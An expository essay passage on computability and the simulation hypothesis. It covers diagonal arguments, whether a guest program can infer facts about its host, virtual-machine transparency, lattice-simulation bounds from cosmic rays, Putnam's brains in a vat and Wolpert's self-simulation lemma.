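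MacKay's argument doesn't require a paradox. Its second half assumes that the prediction has a fixed point, and the difficulty is that the prediction is correct only if she accepts it. COMPLIANT has the same feature. But the argument does need the premise about brains that her choice depends on whether she believes the prediction. Believing it surely changes something in her brain, but it may not change what she does. If she would order soup whether or not she believed the prediction "soup", the prediction is true either way, and she would be wrong to reject it.

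Syrakos discusses a device that does not involve a brain. It has a green bulb, a red bulb, and a button of each colour. Pressing either button makes the bulb of the other colour light up at a set time. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being who knows the complete state of the universe and all its laws, has to predict which bulb will light up and press the button of that colour to register the prediction. The prediction is wrong whichever button the demon presses.

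Some philosophers have concluded that a deterministic universe can be unpredictable even to someone who knows everything about it. Syrakos replies that the demon's task is impossible because it must interfere with the device in a way that makes its own prediction false. This seems right, since a demon that planned to press the green button could write "red" on a piece of paper and be correct, provided the paper had no effect on the wiring.

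Syrakos also holds that the halting problem and Rice's theorem are irrelevant to the device, because they concern unlimited time, whereas the bulb lights up at a known moment. The device involves no undecidable question, but its wiring applies the same rule as CONTRARY, a swap of two answers with no fixed point, so the comparison with the halting proof is more useful than he allows. The halting theorem is more general, since it rules out every possible checker.

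### Lloyd on deciding in advance

Lloyd applies the diagonal argument to what he calls *deciders*. A decider takes in the information needed for a decision, processes it and answers yes or no. His examples include a thermostat and a dog that has to fight or flee. He assumes that a Turing machine could in principle simulate the physical process that produces a decider's answer. The halting theorem then implies that no general method can determine whether a decider will ever reach a decision, and that a decider able to simulate any other decider can't answer every question about its own future behaviour.

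Real decisions have deadlines, and this weakens the result. If the dog has not decided to flee by a certain moment, it must fight. Lloyd therefore counts silence at the deadline as a no. Every decision is now computable, because anyone can run the decider until the deadline and see what it does. What remains is how long a prediction takes, and here Lloyd adapts a proof that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965:

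1. Suppose that a method F can find out, within the deadline, what any decider will answer to any question.
2. Build a decider g that takes the text of a decider k, uses F to find out what k would answer when given its own text, and gives the opposite answer.
3. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so if F meets the deadline, g does too.
4. Give g its own text. It answers the opposite of what F found that g would answer, so F was wrong.

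Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts. This follows from the diagonal argument, together with a way of counting steps. The decider, g, is CONTRARY with a time limit. Lloyd's sketch of the proof ignores the few steps g needs to reverse the answer, so strictly it shows only that the method can't be faster than g by more than those few steps.

Lloyd also draws a stronger conclusion, that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. The proof doesn't support this, because it shows only that a *general* method is *sometimes* slower. Many individual decisions have short cuts:

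```
x = 0
repeat 1,000,000 times: x = 1 - x
print x
```

This program switches x between 0 and 1 a million times and then prints 0. A reader can predict the output almost immediately, because a million is an even number. Showing that a particular decision has no shortcut would require a separate argument about that decision.

He claims that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". This is true of a decider that simulates its own steps one at a time. A decider could instead look for a shortcut in its own code. If it found one and trusted the result, it would have reached its decision early and would no longer need the slow procedure.

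Lloyd thinks these limits explain why people feel free even if the world is deterministic, since they usually can't know what they will decide until they have worked through the decision. The test in his title consists of four questions a decider answers about itself: whether it is a decider, whether a computer could in principle simulate its reasoning, whether it can at least partly simulate itself and others, and whether it can predict its own decisions. A decider that truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe it has free will. The thermostat fails the test because it is too simple to simulate anything.

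One of Lloyd's own examples shows how little computation someone else can need to predict a person's decision. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that he might choose anything, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew that he would because she could remember the earlier lunches, so she did not have to simulate his brain.

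## A guest program asking about the machine that runs it

Suppose somebody wanted to rewrite the arcade game in the laptop's emulator to display how many steps the laptop takes to imitate one step of the arcade machine. This number involves no paradox like the one in CONTRARY, and a person with access to the laptop could count the steps. The difficulty is that the game is a guest, and the number is a fact about its host. Wilson, Dickey and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* that no guest can compute the time or memory its host spends on it.

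### A machine with two clocks

The model is a version of Turing's universal machine in which a *global machine* (the host) simulates a *local machine* (the guest). The global machine's tape has three parts, which hold the local machine's coded rules, the local machine's own tape, and scratch space. The local machine can read and write only its own tape.

The global clock advances at every step of the host. The local clock advances only when the host has finished applying the guest's rules to update its tape and internal state. In one example, the host completes one update at global time 1 and the next at global time 10, so it takes nine steps while the guest takes one. The guest's tape may be half rewritten during those nine steps, but the guest can't read it in that state because it carries out no instructions between updates.

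Wilson and colleagues define a *simulation property* as any function, other than a constant one, of the states that the global tape passes through between two ticks of the local clock. Their theorem says that no local machine can compute a simulation property without getting the answer from the global machine. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a local machine computes a simulation property R.
2. R is not constant, so its value depends on the tape states between two ticks.
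3. The local machine therefore needs access to those states.
4. By the definition of the local clock, it can't read or write anything between ticks, which contradicts step 3.

The results about time and memory follow if both are simulation properties. In the example, the global tape passes through eight states between times 1 and 10, and the number of host steps is always one more than the number of these states. The memory in use is also a function of these states, because anyone who could see them could count the occupied squares.

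### Where the proof falls short

Wilson and colleagues call these problems undecidable "in the same sense as the Halting problem". But the halting proof is a diagonal argument, which works by reversing the answer of a program assumed to solve the problem. The proof about guests has no such step and relies entirely on the guest having no channel to the host's workings.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because a process that lacks access to a fact can sometimes infer it. For example, while the host computes the guest's next configuration, the global tape still holds the guest's present one. The first symbol of the guest's tape at that moment counts as a simulation property under the definition, but the guest can compute it easily because it could have read the same symbol just before the interval began.

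A guest can sometimes even compute how many steps its host takes for each guest step. If the host always takes exactly nine, a guest that prints "9" is right, though it could be right by luck. It can work out the number if a programmer builds the host's complete rules and starting arrangement into it. By Kleene's theorem, the guest can also compute its own text, so it can simulate the host running that text and count the host steps for each guest step. It gets the count for the first guest step long after that step is over, but the count is correct.

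The theorem therefore fails for some fixed pairs of host and guest. In both cases, though, the guest is right only because its text happens to match its host. On a slower host, it would print the same number, which would be wrong.

### Two hosts, one history

A sound argument compares two hosts. Suppose that host A takes 10 steps for each guest step and host B takes 1,000. Both run the example machine that writes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on:

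| Guest steps | Guest's tape and internal state | Steps taken by A | Steps taken by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | blank, q1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, q2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 01, q1 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 010, q2 | 30 | 3,000 |

The second column is the guest's *history*, the sequence of its complete configurations. Any guest starts in the same configuration on A and B, and its rules alone determine each later configuration, so its history is the same on both hosts. If it prints "10" at its 500th step on A, it also prints "10" at its 500th step on B, where the right answer is 1,000. Because the right answer differs between the hosts, no guest can answer correctly on both.

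The argument holds however powerful the guest is. Even a guest that could solve the halting problem would print the same answer on both hosts. Random choices don't help either, provided both hosts supply them with the same probabilities. A guest that is right nine times out of ten on A can then be right at most one time in ten on B.

The same reasoning applies to every fact on which two such hosts differ, including what they are made of, how much scratch space they use, and whether one of them stopped for a year between two guest steps. A guest can infer only what is true of every host that could have produced its history. For example, any such host must have had enough memory to keep track of the guest's present configuration.

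In an appendix on randomized machines, Wilson and colleagues come close to this argument. They observe that if two different intervals of global time can leave the guest with the same information, the guest can't tell which interval has passed. This is a better reason for their conclusion than the proof in the main text.

They also show that the guest's rules can include an instruction that makes the host compute any computable function and write the result on the guest's tape. However long this takes the host, it takes the guest one step. Wilson and colleagues use this to argue that a non-quantum computer could run a world that obeys quantum mechanics. Describing the quantum state of n two-state particles takes 2^n numbers, so each guest step could take the host an enormous time, but the delay would leave no trace in the guest's history.

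They compare the two clocks to time dilation in special relativity, with the number of host steps per guest step corresponding to the factor by which a moving clock runs slow. The analogy is loose because only the host in the model has access to both clocks. In relativity, two observers in steady relative motion each measure the other's clock as slow, and either can calculate the factor from their relative speed.

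### An encrypted host

A host can also run a guest in a form that nobody looking at the host could recognise. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) gives the extreme case, which uses *fully homomorphic encryption*, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the output with the key gives the same result as computing on the original data.

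A very small example shows the idea. Suppose that the guest has one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips at every step. The encryption adds a secret key bit to it, which changes the bit if the key is 1 and leaves it alone if the key is 0:

| Guest step | Guest's bit | Stored bit, key 0 | Stored bit, key 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The host flips the stored bit at each step without needing the key or the guest's bit. Without the key, an engineer who finds a 1 in the host's memory can't tell whether the guest's bit is 0 or 1. This toy encryption works only for flipping a bit, but the full method works for any program.

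Wolpert imagines beings who run an encrypted simulation of a whole universe and then lose the key. The simulation continues accurately, but it looks like random noise to the beings, who can no longer read it without an enormous amount of computing. The simulation's inhabitants have the same history they would have on an unencrypted host, so nothing they observe could show that they are encrypted.

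The encrypted host appears to be full of noise, but it passes the test that showed the rock warming in the sun wasn't computing a repeated NOT. If someone changed the guest's starting bit from 0 to 1 and encrypted it with the same key, the host would go through the correct new sequence. The match holds under other conditions too. The decoding is very hard to find, but losing the key doesn't change what the host does.

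### Clocks, shortages and errors

The two-host argument assumes *isolation*, meaning that the host affects the process only through the rules the process is meant to follow. Wolpert precisely defines a related condition for a computer inside a universe. The computer is "shielded" after step k if its state at the later time of interest does not depend on the state of the rest of the universe at step k. Real guests rarely meet conditions like these.

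An outside clock breaks the guest's isolation. Suppose hosts A and B both take a billion steps a second and relay the clock's signal to the guest once a second. Between signals, the guest takes 100 million steps on A and 1 million on B. Its histories on the two hosts therefore differ, and it can tell the hosts apart by counting its steps.

But the count gives only the number of guest steps per second. A third host that took 10 million steps a second and used 10 for each guest step would also run 1 million guest steps between signals. The guest's histories on this host and on B are the same, so the original argument applies. To work out the number of host steps per guest step, the guest would also need the host's speed as a built-in fact. It would have to assume that the signals arrive on time too, since delaying them could make a host look faster.

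Isolation can also fail because the host's resources are finite. If a guest keeps requesting memory, the host must eventually refuse or crash. The guest can use a refusal to compute an upper bound on the memory available to it. A crash ends the guest before it can compute anything from the event, though a person who restarts it could supply the information.

The host may also make errors. If the guest has the input and the function the host was supposed to compute, it can check the host's result by recomputing it. Wilson and colleagues show that uncertainty about the input can hide the error. Suppose the host should square a number, and the guest's measurements only narrow the number to 3, 4 or 5. If the number is 4 and the host returns 20, the guest can detect the error, because 20 is not the square of any of the three. But it can't detect the error if the host returns 25, because that would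 be correct if the number were 5.

This assumes that the host makes no mistakes while the guest is checking. A host may also be able to rewrite the guest's tape. Wilson and colleagues consider a guest that always accepts or rejects a result within a limited time. Such a host can try different tape contents in its scratch space until it finds some that make the guest accept, if any exist, and then write them to the guest's tape. A guest can therefore rely on its error checks only if the host doesn't alter the guest's memory.

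### Virtual machines

Engineers have to decide how much isolation a guest needs. A virtual machine is an imitation of a whole computer, on which an operating system can run as a guest, and the program that provides it is a virtual machine monitor. Popek and Goldberg, in *Formal Requirements for Virtualizable Third Generation Architectures* (1974), set out what such a monitor must do. Lecture slides from UMass summarise three requirements:

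- **Equivalence:** the virtual machine must look like the bare hardware, though it may be smaller.
- **Resource control:** the monitor must manage all the resources.
- **Efficiency:** the virtual machine must be nearly as fast as the hardware.

Imitating every instruction would be too slow, so the monitor lets most of the guest's instructions run directly on the real processor. It has to step in when an instruction would reveal or change the host's settings. Notre Dame's *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* explains that, for this to work, every *sensitive* instruction must be *privileged*. An instruction is sensitive if it reads or changes the settings reserved for the operating system, and privileged if the processor interrupts it when an ordinary program attempts it. When this condition holds, the monitor can take over at each interruption and give the guest the value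 that its imitated machine would have given.

If a sensitive instruction does not cause an interruption, it can give the guest a fact about the real host, so it is a channel in the sense used earlier. Popek and Goldberg mention that the DEC PDP-10, a computer of the period, could not support virtual machines.

The required equivalence allows a program to behave differently on the virtual machine because of timing or because fewer resources are available. These differences are hard to avoid, since the monitor itself uses time and memory. Even when a virtual machine meets all the 1974 conditions, the guest's clock can therefore show delays and its memory can run out early.

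*Compatibility is Not Transparency* (Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, 2007) argues that engineers can't make a virtual machine transparent in practice. A virtual machine is *compatible* if it runs the same software as the real hardware, and *transparent* if even a determined investigator inside it can't distinguish it from the real hardware. According to the paper, the features that make a monitor fast also make its timing different from that of a physical machine. This contradicts the earlier assumption that better compatibility and speed would eventually bring transparency.

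A monitor could hide its delays by slowing down the guest's clocks. But almost any operation that takes a predictable time can serve as a clock, and all of these would have to agree. At the extreme, the monitor would have to simulate the timing of the entire computer, which the paper estimates would make it about 25,000 times slower. A network connection makes the delays even harder to hide, because every message from outside carries some information about time, and the guest's clocks fall further behind outside clocks the longer the monitor spends making them agree.

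This argument is convincing for machines that people want to use, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger phrase, "fundamentally infeasible". A host with enough memory, no outside connection and no need to be fast could give the guest exactly the history that the physical machine would have given. The paper itself rejects full timing simulation only for systems with a network connection.

An investigator inside a virtual machine also has the advantage of being able to compare it with other people's records of how the physical machine behaves.

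### A universe computed on a lattice

Someone who wonders whether the universe is running on a computer has no original to compare it with. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, therefore asked what traces one simulation method would leave. Physicists already use this method to compute the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. It replaces continuous space and time with a *lattice*, a grid of separate points, in a region a few femtometres across. A femtometre is 10^-15 metres, roughly the size of a proton.

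Finer lattices are more accurate but require much more computation. For a region of fixed size, the amount of computation grows roughly as 1/b^6, where b is the distance between neighbouring points, so a lattice ten times finer requires about a million times as much. Anyone simulating a universe with limited resources would have a reason to make b as large as they could.

Beane and colleagues looked for effects of b in three kinds of measurement. On the simplest kind of lattice, a particle's magnetism changes by an amount proportional to the particle's mass times b. Theory and experiment at the time disagreed slightly about the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. If the lattice caused the whole disagreement, b would be about 5 × 10^-9 femtometres, which they took as an approximate upper limit. Comparing two ways of measuring the strength of electromagnetism gave a limit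 about ten times smaller.

The strictest limit comes from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. In quantum mechanics, a particle with more momentum has a shorter wavelength, and a lattice can't carry waves much shorter than the distance b between its points. Particles on the lattice therefore have a maximum energy of about 1/b in natural units. Cosmic rays reach energies of around 10^11 GeV, where their numbers fall off. The lattice must allow particles at least this energetic, so b can be no larger than about 10^-12 femtometres, or a trillionth of the size of a proton.

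Physicists had predicted the fall-off without assuming a lattice, because particles with so much energy lose some of it in collisions with the faint radiation that fills space. The fall-off alone is therefore not evidence of a lattice. On a cubic lattice, the relation between energy and momentum depends on the direction of travel, so if the lattice caused the fall-off, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive unevenly, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If b is much smaller than the limit, the collisions remove the energetic particles that would have revealed the pattern.

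To derive the limit, Beane and colleagues assume that the simulators use a classical computer, a rigid cubic lattice, and methods resembling early versions of present-day ones. They also assume that every particle, including composite ones such as the proton, follows the lattice's relation between energy and momentum. Finally, they assume that someone will learn how to put gravity and the whole weak nuclear force on a lattice, which nobody yet knows how to do. Better simulation methods would greatly weaken the two limits from magnetism and electromagnetism but would not remove the lattice's maximum energy.

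They end with a more general argument. If the simulators' resources are finite, the lattice spacing b can't be zero, so it is always possible in principle for the simulated beings to discover the simulators. This is the failure of isolation through finite resources, applied to a universe. A lattice simulation must differ from continuous space, but the difference could be far too small for any instrument the inhabitants could build to detect. A simulator might also avoid using a fixed lattice.

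A cubic pattern in the cosmic rays would not settle whether anyone is running the universe, because space might be a lattice with no computer behind it. Inhabitants of that universe and of a perfect simulation of it would have the same history, so no measurement could tell them which one they were in. The pattern would be evidence about the rules the universe follows, and people might reasonably think it made a simulation more likely. So far the evidence points the other way. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's view that searches for step-by-step natural laws have found nothing, and that such laws usually conflict with the symmetries of Einstein's theories.

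### What "machine" refers to

Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) gives a reason to doubt that a guest can even ask about its host, an assumption behind the arguments so far. Putnam begins with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so the trail doesn't depict him. Putnam concludes that a picture or a word needs more than resemblance to refer to something, and that reference to things in the world requires the right kind of causal contact with them.

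He then supposes that all thinking beings have always been brains in a vat, connected to a computer that gives them the experiences of an ordinary world. Such a brain has never had contact with a tree. If its word "tree" refers to anything, it refers to the trees in the computer's imitation, or to whatever in the program causes the brain's experiences of trees. Likewise, its word "vat" refers to imitation vats, not the vat that contains it. The brain's thought "I am a brain in a vat" is therefore false, because in the imitation it has a body and is not in a vat. The thought is also false for someone with an ordinary body. So nobody can truly think it, at least if their words have always referred in this way.

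Suppose a guest that can use language has always lived in a simulated world that contains simulated laptops. On Putnam's view, its word "machine" refers to those laptops, which are records in the host's memory. None of them runs the guest, so the phrase "the machine that runs me" refers to nothing. The host causes all of the guest's experiences, those of rivers as much as those of laptops, so this causal link doesn't connect the host to the word "machine" in particular.

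David Chalmers replies to Putnam in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003). He accepts that Putnam's argument may work for words tied to particular things in the speaker's world. If "the Matrix" means the system in the film *The Matrix*, which I have seen, I can't be inside it. But "a matrix" is a general term for any computer simulation of a world, and I might be in one of those. Similarly, "brain" may refer only to a kind of biological organ found in my world, but I can avoid the word by asking whether my mind receives its inputs from a computer simulation and sends its outputs to it. Chalmers argues that Putnam's reasoning doesn't rule this out.

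The reply seems right for "machine". Turing defined his machines by their states, symbols and rules, so a guest could understand the definition without contact with any particular machine. It could then ask whether something outside its world is carrying out its rules, and how many steps that takes. The reply is harder to apply to "silicon". If the guest's word refers to the stuff in its simulated chips, its question "Is my host made of silicon?" isn't about the material an engineer outside would call silicon.

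Putnam's argument also assumes the brains have always been in the vat. Someone put there yesterday would still use "vat" to refer to real vats, because they had encountered vats before. A guest that received descriptions of the host from people outside would also have some contact with it, so the guest's words could refer to the host's machinery even if it couldn't check the descriptions.

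## A computer that simulates the universe it is in

Wolpert, whose paper also describes the encrypted host, proves that under two assumptions a universe could contain a computer that simulates it. In this *self-simulation*, the computer would work out the complete state of its universe at a chosen moment, including its own state. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in December 2025. A Santa Fe Institute news release, *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), presents the paper as the first precise account of what it would mean for one universe to simulate another.

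### A universe in two parts

In Wolpert's model, a universe consists of a computer and its environment, which is everything else. If W is the set of possible states of the environment and N is the set of possible states of the computer, the universe is:

```
V = W × N
```

This means that each state of the universe V is a pair (w, n), with one state from W and one from N. W is finite, but N is infinite because the computer can always add more memory. Time passes in steps, and chance plays no part. The laws of the universe form an *evolution function* g, which takes a number of steps t and a starting state and gives the state t steps later:

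```
g(t, w0, n0) = (wt, nt)
```

Wolpert's "universe" may be a simplified description of part of a universe, so the pair can be more or less detailed. For example, n might list every voltage in a laptop or only the contents of its memory.

One universe *simulates* another if its computer can work out any later state of the other universe. More exactly, for every starting state of the other universe and every number of steps Δt, some setup of the simulating universe must make its computer eventually stop with the other universe's state after Δt steps encoded as a single string. The computer doesn't have to pass through the states in between.

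Wolpert assumes that the universe is computable, which means that some program calculates g and always finishes. He calls this the physical Church–Turing thesis. He also assumes that the universe contains a universal computer, which he calls the reverse physical Church–Turing thesis. This means that for any program that finishes on a given input, the universe has a starting state that leads its computer to the program's output. He doesn't claim that our universe satisfies either assumption.

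A universe that contains a universal computer can simulate any computable universe, because the other universe's evolution function is a program that the computer can run. Two computable universes that each contain a universal computer can therefore simulate each other. The Santa Fe Institute points out that this conflicts with the usual picture of higher and lower levels of reality.

### Why self-simulation looks impossible

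None of this shows how a computer could simulate its own universe. To start the simulation, someone must load the computer with the starting state of the universe, which includes the state of the loaded computer. The computer's starting state n must therefore satisfy an equation with n on both sides, and such an equation may have no solution.

There also seems to be an infinite regress. A computer that simulates its universe must simulate a computer that is simulating its universe, and so on, so it might never finish. Another objection is that the computer is only part of the universe, so it would need more power than it has to simulate both itself and everything else. Neukart and colleagues list the impossibility of simulating the universe at full scale from within as one of six constraints on any such simulation.

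If these objections were sound, no universe could satisfy both of Wolpert's assumptions. He is suspicious of the objection about power because it resembles old arguments that nothing could copy itself without destroying itself, and von Neumann's automaton refuted those arguments.

### The self-simulation lemma

The recursion theorem solves the equation. Wolpert proves in his *self-simulation lemma* that if a universe satisfies both assumptions, then for every Δt there is a program n* that makes the universe's computer work out the state of the whole universe after Δt steps, whatever the environment's starting state. He needs a slightly stronger form of the assumption about the computer, in which the computer starts with only the program and takes the environment's starting state as its input. The proof has four steps.

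1. Fix Δt. Consider the task of taking a program text x and an environment state y and calculating g(Δt, y, x). The result is the state, after Δt steps, of a universe that started with its environment in state y and the program x in its computer. The task is computable because g is.
2. By the recursion theorem, some program n* carries out this task with its own text in place of x:

```
run(n*, w0) = g(Δt, w0, n*)    for every w0
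```

3. Load n* into the universe's computer, and let the environment start in any state w0. Because g always gives an answer, n* always finishes, and because the computer is universal, it eventually holds run(n*, w0).
4. By the equation in step 2, the computer now holds g(Δt, w0, n*). This is the state, after Δt steps, of the universe that started with w0 and n*, which is the universe the computer is in.

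The program n* has the laws of its universe and the number Δt built in. It gets its own text by Kleene's construction and reads the state of the environment as data. A mechanical procedure can construct n* from g and Δt, so anyone who knew the laws could find the program.

The regress does no harm because each simulated computer is further behind than the one that simulates it. Suppose the program takes 1,000 steps to simulate one step, and Δt is a million. In its first million steps, the simulated computer simulates 1,000 steps of a second computer. In those 1,000 steps, the second computer simulates one step of a third, which has not simulated anything yet. A run of this kind contains only the levels that the simulation reaches before it ends, although Wolpert writes of an infinite regress of copies of the people in such a universe, like nested dolls.

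Any universal machine can run any program, including a simulation of a universal machine, so a computer can simulate itself without computing anything beyond its powers. The simulation does need extra time and memory, and the objection about power confuses this with a need for greater computing ability. Wolpert's model puts no limit on time or memory, but a laptop with a fixed memory might run out.

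### A universe with one changing bit

In a very small universe, every step can be written out. The environment is a single bit that flips at each step. The computer has a few memory cells and carries out one instruction per step. It has to find the state of the universe after three steps, so Δt = 3. Its instructions are:

1. Copy the environment's bit into memory.
2. Do nothing.
3. Do nothing.
4. Write the opposite of the copied bit.
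5. Write the number 4, and stop.

If the environment starts at 0, the universe goes through these states:

| Time | Environment | Memory | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | blank | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 1 4 | none |

The final memory, 0 1 4, completely describes the universe at time 3, when the memory held 0, the environment was 1 and the next instruction was number 4. If the environment starts at 1, the same instructions produce 1 0 4, which is also correct. The computer flips the copied bit only once, because three flips have the same effect as one.

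This computer doesn't need the recursion theorem because its instructions are wired in, which makes them part of the laws of the universe and not part of the computer's changing state. If the computer held its program in memory, a complete description of the universe at time 3 would have to include the program's text, and the program would need a way to produce its own text.

### Why the answer comes late

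The small computer finishes at time 5, two steps after the moment it describes. Wolpert proves that there is always some delay if the environment has more than one possible state.

Suppose that the computer had finished by time Δt. Since it stops when it finishes, its memory would still hold the answer at time Δt. The answer is a code for the pair (w, n), where w is the state of the environment at time Δt and n is the content of the memory at the same time. If ⟨w, n⟩ stands for this code, then:

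```
n = ⟨w, n⟩
```

If the code for a pair is always longer than either of its parts, this is impossible, because n would have to be longer than itself.

Wolpert's stated assumption is slightly too weak for this proof. He assumes only that a code never gets shorter when it has to include more, so ⟨w, n⟩ and n could be equally long. One standard code lists the pairs of whole numbers in order of their sums, as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 2) and so on, and numbers them from 0, so the pair (0, 1) gets the number 1. With this code, a computer with 1 in its memory and an environment in state 0 would hold a correct description of the whole universe at that moment. A code that writes out both parts with a marker between them easily closes this gap, because it is always longer than either part.

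The delay affects only descriptions that include the computer. In the one-bit universe, a computer could work out the environment's state after a million steps almost immediately, because it needs at most one flip. But a computer that simulates itself, like a program that simulates its own first n steps, gets the description of its own state too late to do anything that would make the description false.

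The delay also need not grow steadily. Wolpert notes that the program for a later moment may finish sooner than the program for an earlier one, as long as each finishes after the moment it describes.

### Copying and waiting

A computer can satisfy Wolpert's definition by what he calls cheating. In the most blatant case, the computer stays blank until time Δt and then copies the state of the environment into its memory. Because the computer was blank at time Δt, the copy is a complete description of the universe at that moment. Wolpert excludes this case by requiring the computer to be shielded, so that after some early step the environment can no longer affect it.

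Shielding doesn't exclude the method in the one-bit universe. That computer reads the environment once, waits, and writes its report. It can describe itself at time 3 without simulating itself because it has done almost nothing by then. Wolpert describes a general version for any environment, with a counter that times the wait, and acknowledges that one might call this a milder type of cheating.

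A computer can also use the method without ever being idle. It first copies the environment's starting state onto its tape, finishing at time t1. It then records its own internal state at t1, computes the environment's state at t1, and records that too. When it finishes, at t2, its tape holds the complete state of the universe at t1. It then does the same for t2, finishing at t3, and so on.

The computer never has to copy its old tape, because the old tape already forms the first part of the new record. The tape gets longer each time, so a computer with limited memory would eventually have to stop. The computer also gets descriptions only of the moments t1, t2, t3 and so on, not of the times between them.

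These cases make it less clear what a self-simulating computer has found out about its host. If the test is whether the computer's answer would change when its environment did, copying is the best method, because it works whatever the laws of the universe are. The shielded computer in the one-bit universe would give a wrong answer if the bit stopped flipping. But copying only reads the environment's state through a channel, while the shielded computer infers that state when it can't observe it.

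Its results about itself are much less impressive. The 0 that describes its memory at time 3 is the same 0 that was stored there at that time. The number 4 is built in, so if the computer ran at half speed, it would still report, falsely, that it had reached instruction 4 at time 3.

The program n* in Wolpert's proof depends on built-in facts in the same way. It contains g, which covers how the computer's parts work and how fast they run. Self-simulation can't supply these facts, because the program needs them before it can start. The lemma shows that a process given the complete laws of its universe and the complete state of its surroundings can infer every later state of its host. It doesn't show how a process could get either. In separate work on what he calls inference devices, Wolpert has studied what a device inside a universe can learn about the rest of it.

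### From the model to our universe

Wolpert imagines someone who loads a laptop with the state of everything outside it, including themselves, then isolates the laptop and starts the program. Loading the laptop may be impossible in our universe, even in principle, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from exactly copying an unknown quantum state. Wolpert leaves open whether this rules out self-simulation at the quantum level.

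Wolpert also gives an example of a universal computer that obeys Newton's laws, made of masses that move under gravity in a vacuum. He labels each starting arrangement of the masses with a starting configuration of a universal Turing machine, and each later arrangement with the configuration the machine would have reached by then. This has much the same problem as labelling the temperatures of a rock, because the masses would move in the same way whichever universal machine he chose, and someone would have to run the machine to find the right label for an arrangement. A laptop with extendable memory is a better example. Wolpert also cites many other designs for Newtonian computers, though he says they typically need infinitely precise measurements.

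His most striking conclusion is that people in a self-simulating universe might be both running the simulation and inside it, with no experiment that could tell them which. The lemma alone does not establish this. His definition of simulation requires only a final state, and a program may reach that state by a shortcut, just as the computer in the one-bit universe replaces three flips with one. A program that used a shortcut to compute someone's state next Tuesday might not compute anything that corresponds to their state on Monday.

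Wolpert says his results also hold for simulations that output a whole series of states, which is a better basis for the conclusion. But his model doesn't distinguish between real and simulated universes. The lemma also gives no argument that computing a person's states is enough to produce a person.

### Which universes can simulate themselves

Wolpert uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide which universes can simulate themselves. He derives similar results about which universes contain a universal computer, which ones a given universe can simulate, and which can simulate themselves up to some limit on Δt but not for every later moment.

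Rice's theorem doesn't quite fit here because it covers all program texts, including those of programs that never finish on some inputs. Such programs don't describe a universe, because an evolution function must give a state for every time. An appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof of the theorem, which relies on programs that may never finish.

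This matters most for the result about which universes a given universe can simulate. The theorem requires some programs to have the property and others to lack it, and Wolpert's only examples of programs that lack it are ones that don't always finish. A universe with a universal computer can simulate every computable universe, so for such a universe the undecidable question is only whether a program describes a universe at all.

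A different argument shows that the main result is true even for programs that do describe universes. It starts with a universe that can simulate itself and any program p, then changes the universe's laws so that if p stops after s steps, the computer's memory goes blank at time s and stays blank. The new laws are still computable, because running p for t steps shows whether the memory is blank at time t. If p never stops, the change has no effect and the universe can still simulate itself. If p stops, the computer can't keep any answer, so the universe can't simulate itself. A procedure that could always decide whether a universe can simulate itself would therefore solve the halting problem.

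Wolpert adds that our universe might simulate itself accurately only until some future time, when the simulated people and the people running the simulation would begin to differ. He says we can never be sure this is not the case. Undecidability doesn't establish his claim, because people who knew the laws of their own universe might still be able to prove the answer for that universe.

### An argument from incompleteness

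Wolpert's lemma applies only to a computable universe. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that our universe is not computable and is therefore "definitely not a simulation". Their argument has five steps:

1. A complete theory of quantum gravity, which would explain how space and time arise, would be a formal system. It would have a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules of proof, it would be consistent, and it would be able to express arithmetic.
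2. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some statements in the language of such a system are true but have no proof in it.
3. Some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. Nature must therefore include something that goes beyond algorithms. Faizal and colleagues represent it with an "external truth predicate", which marks statements as true although no procedure can list them all.
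5. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave these truths out.

Gödel's theorem itself is not in dispute. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) gives its three conditions: some algorithm can list everything the formal system proves, the system is consistent, and it can express elementary arithmetic. The statement Gödel constructed amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". Proving it would lead to a contradiction, so a consistent system can't prove it, which makes the statement true.

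Faizal and colleagues also use a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about complexity. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. They take the theorem to mean that a formal system can't decide any sentence above a certain complexity. This can't be right, because if s is a very long string with no pattern, the sentence "s = s" is also very complex but has a one-line proof. As Wolpert describes the theorem, nobody can prove that a particular string has a high complexity.

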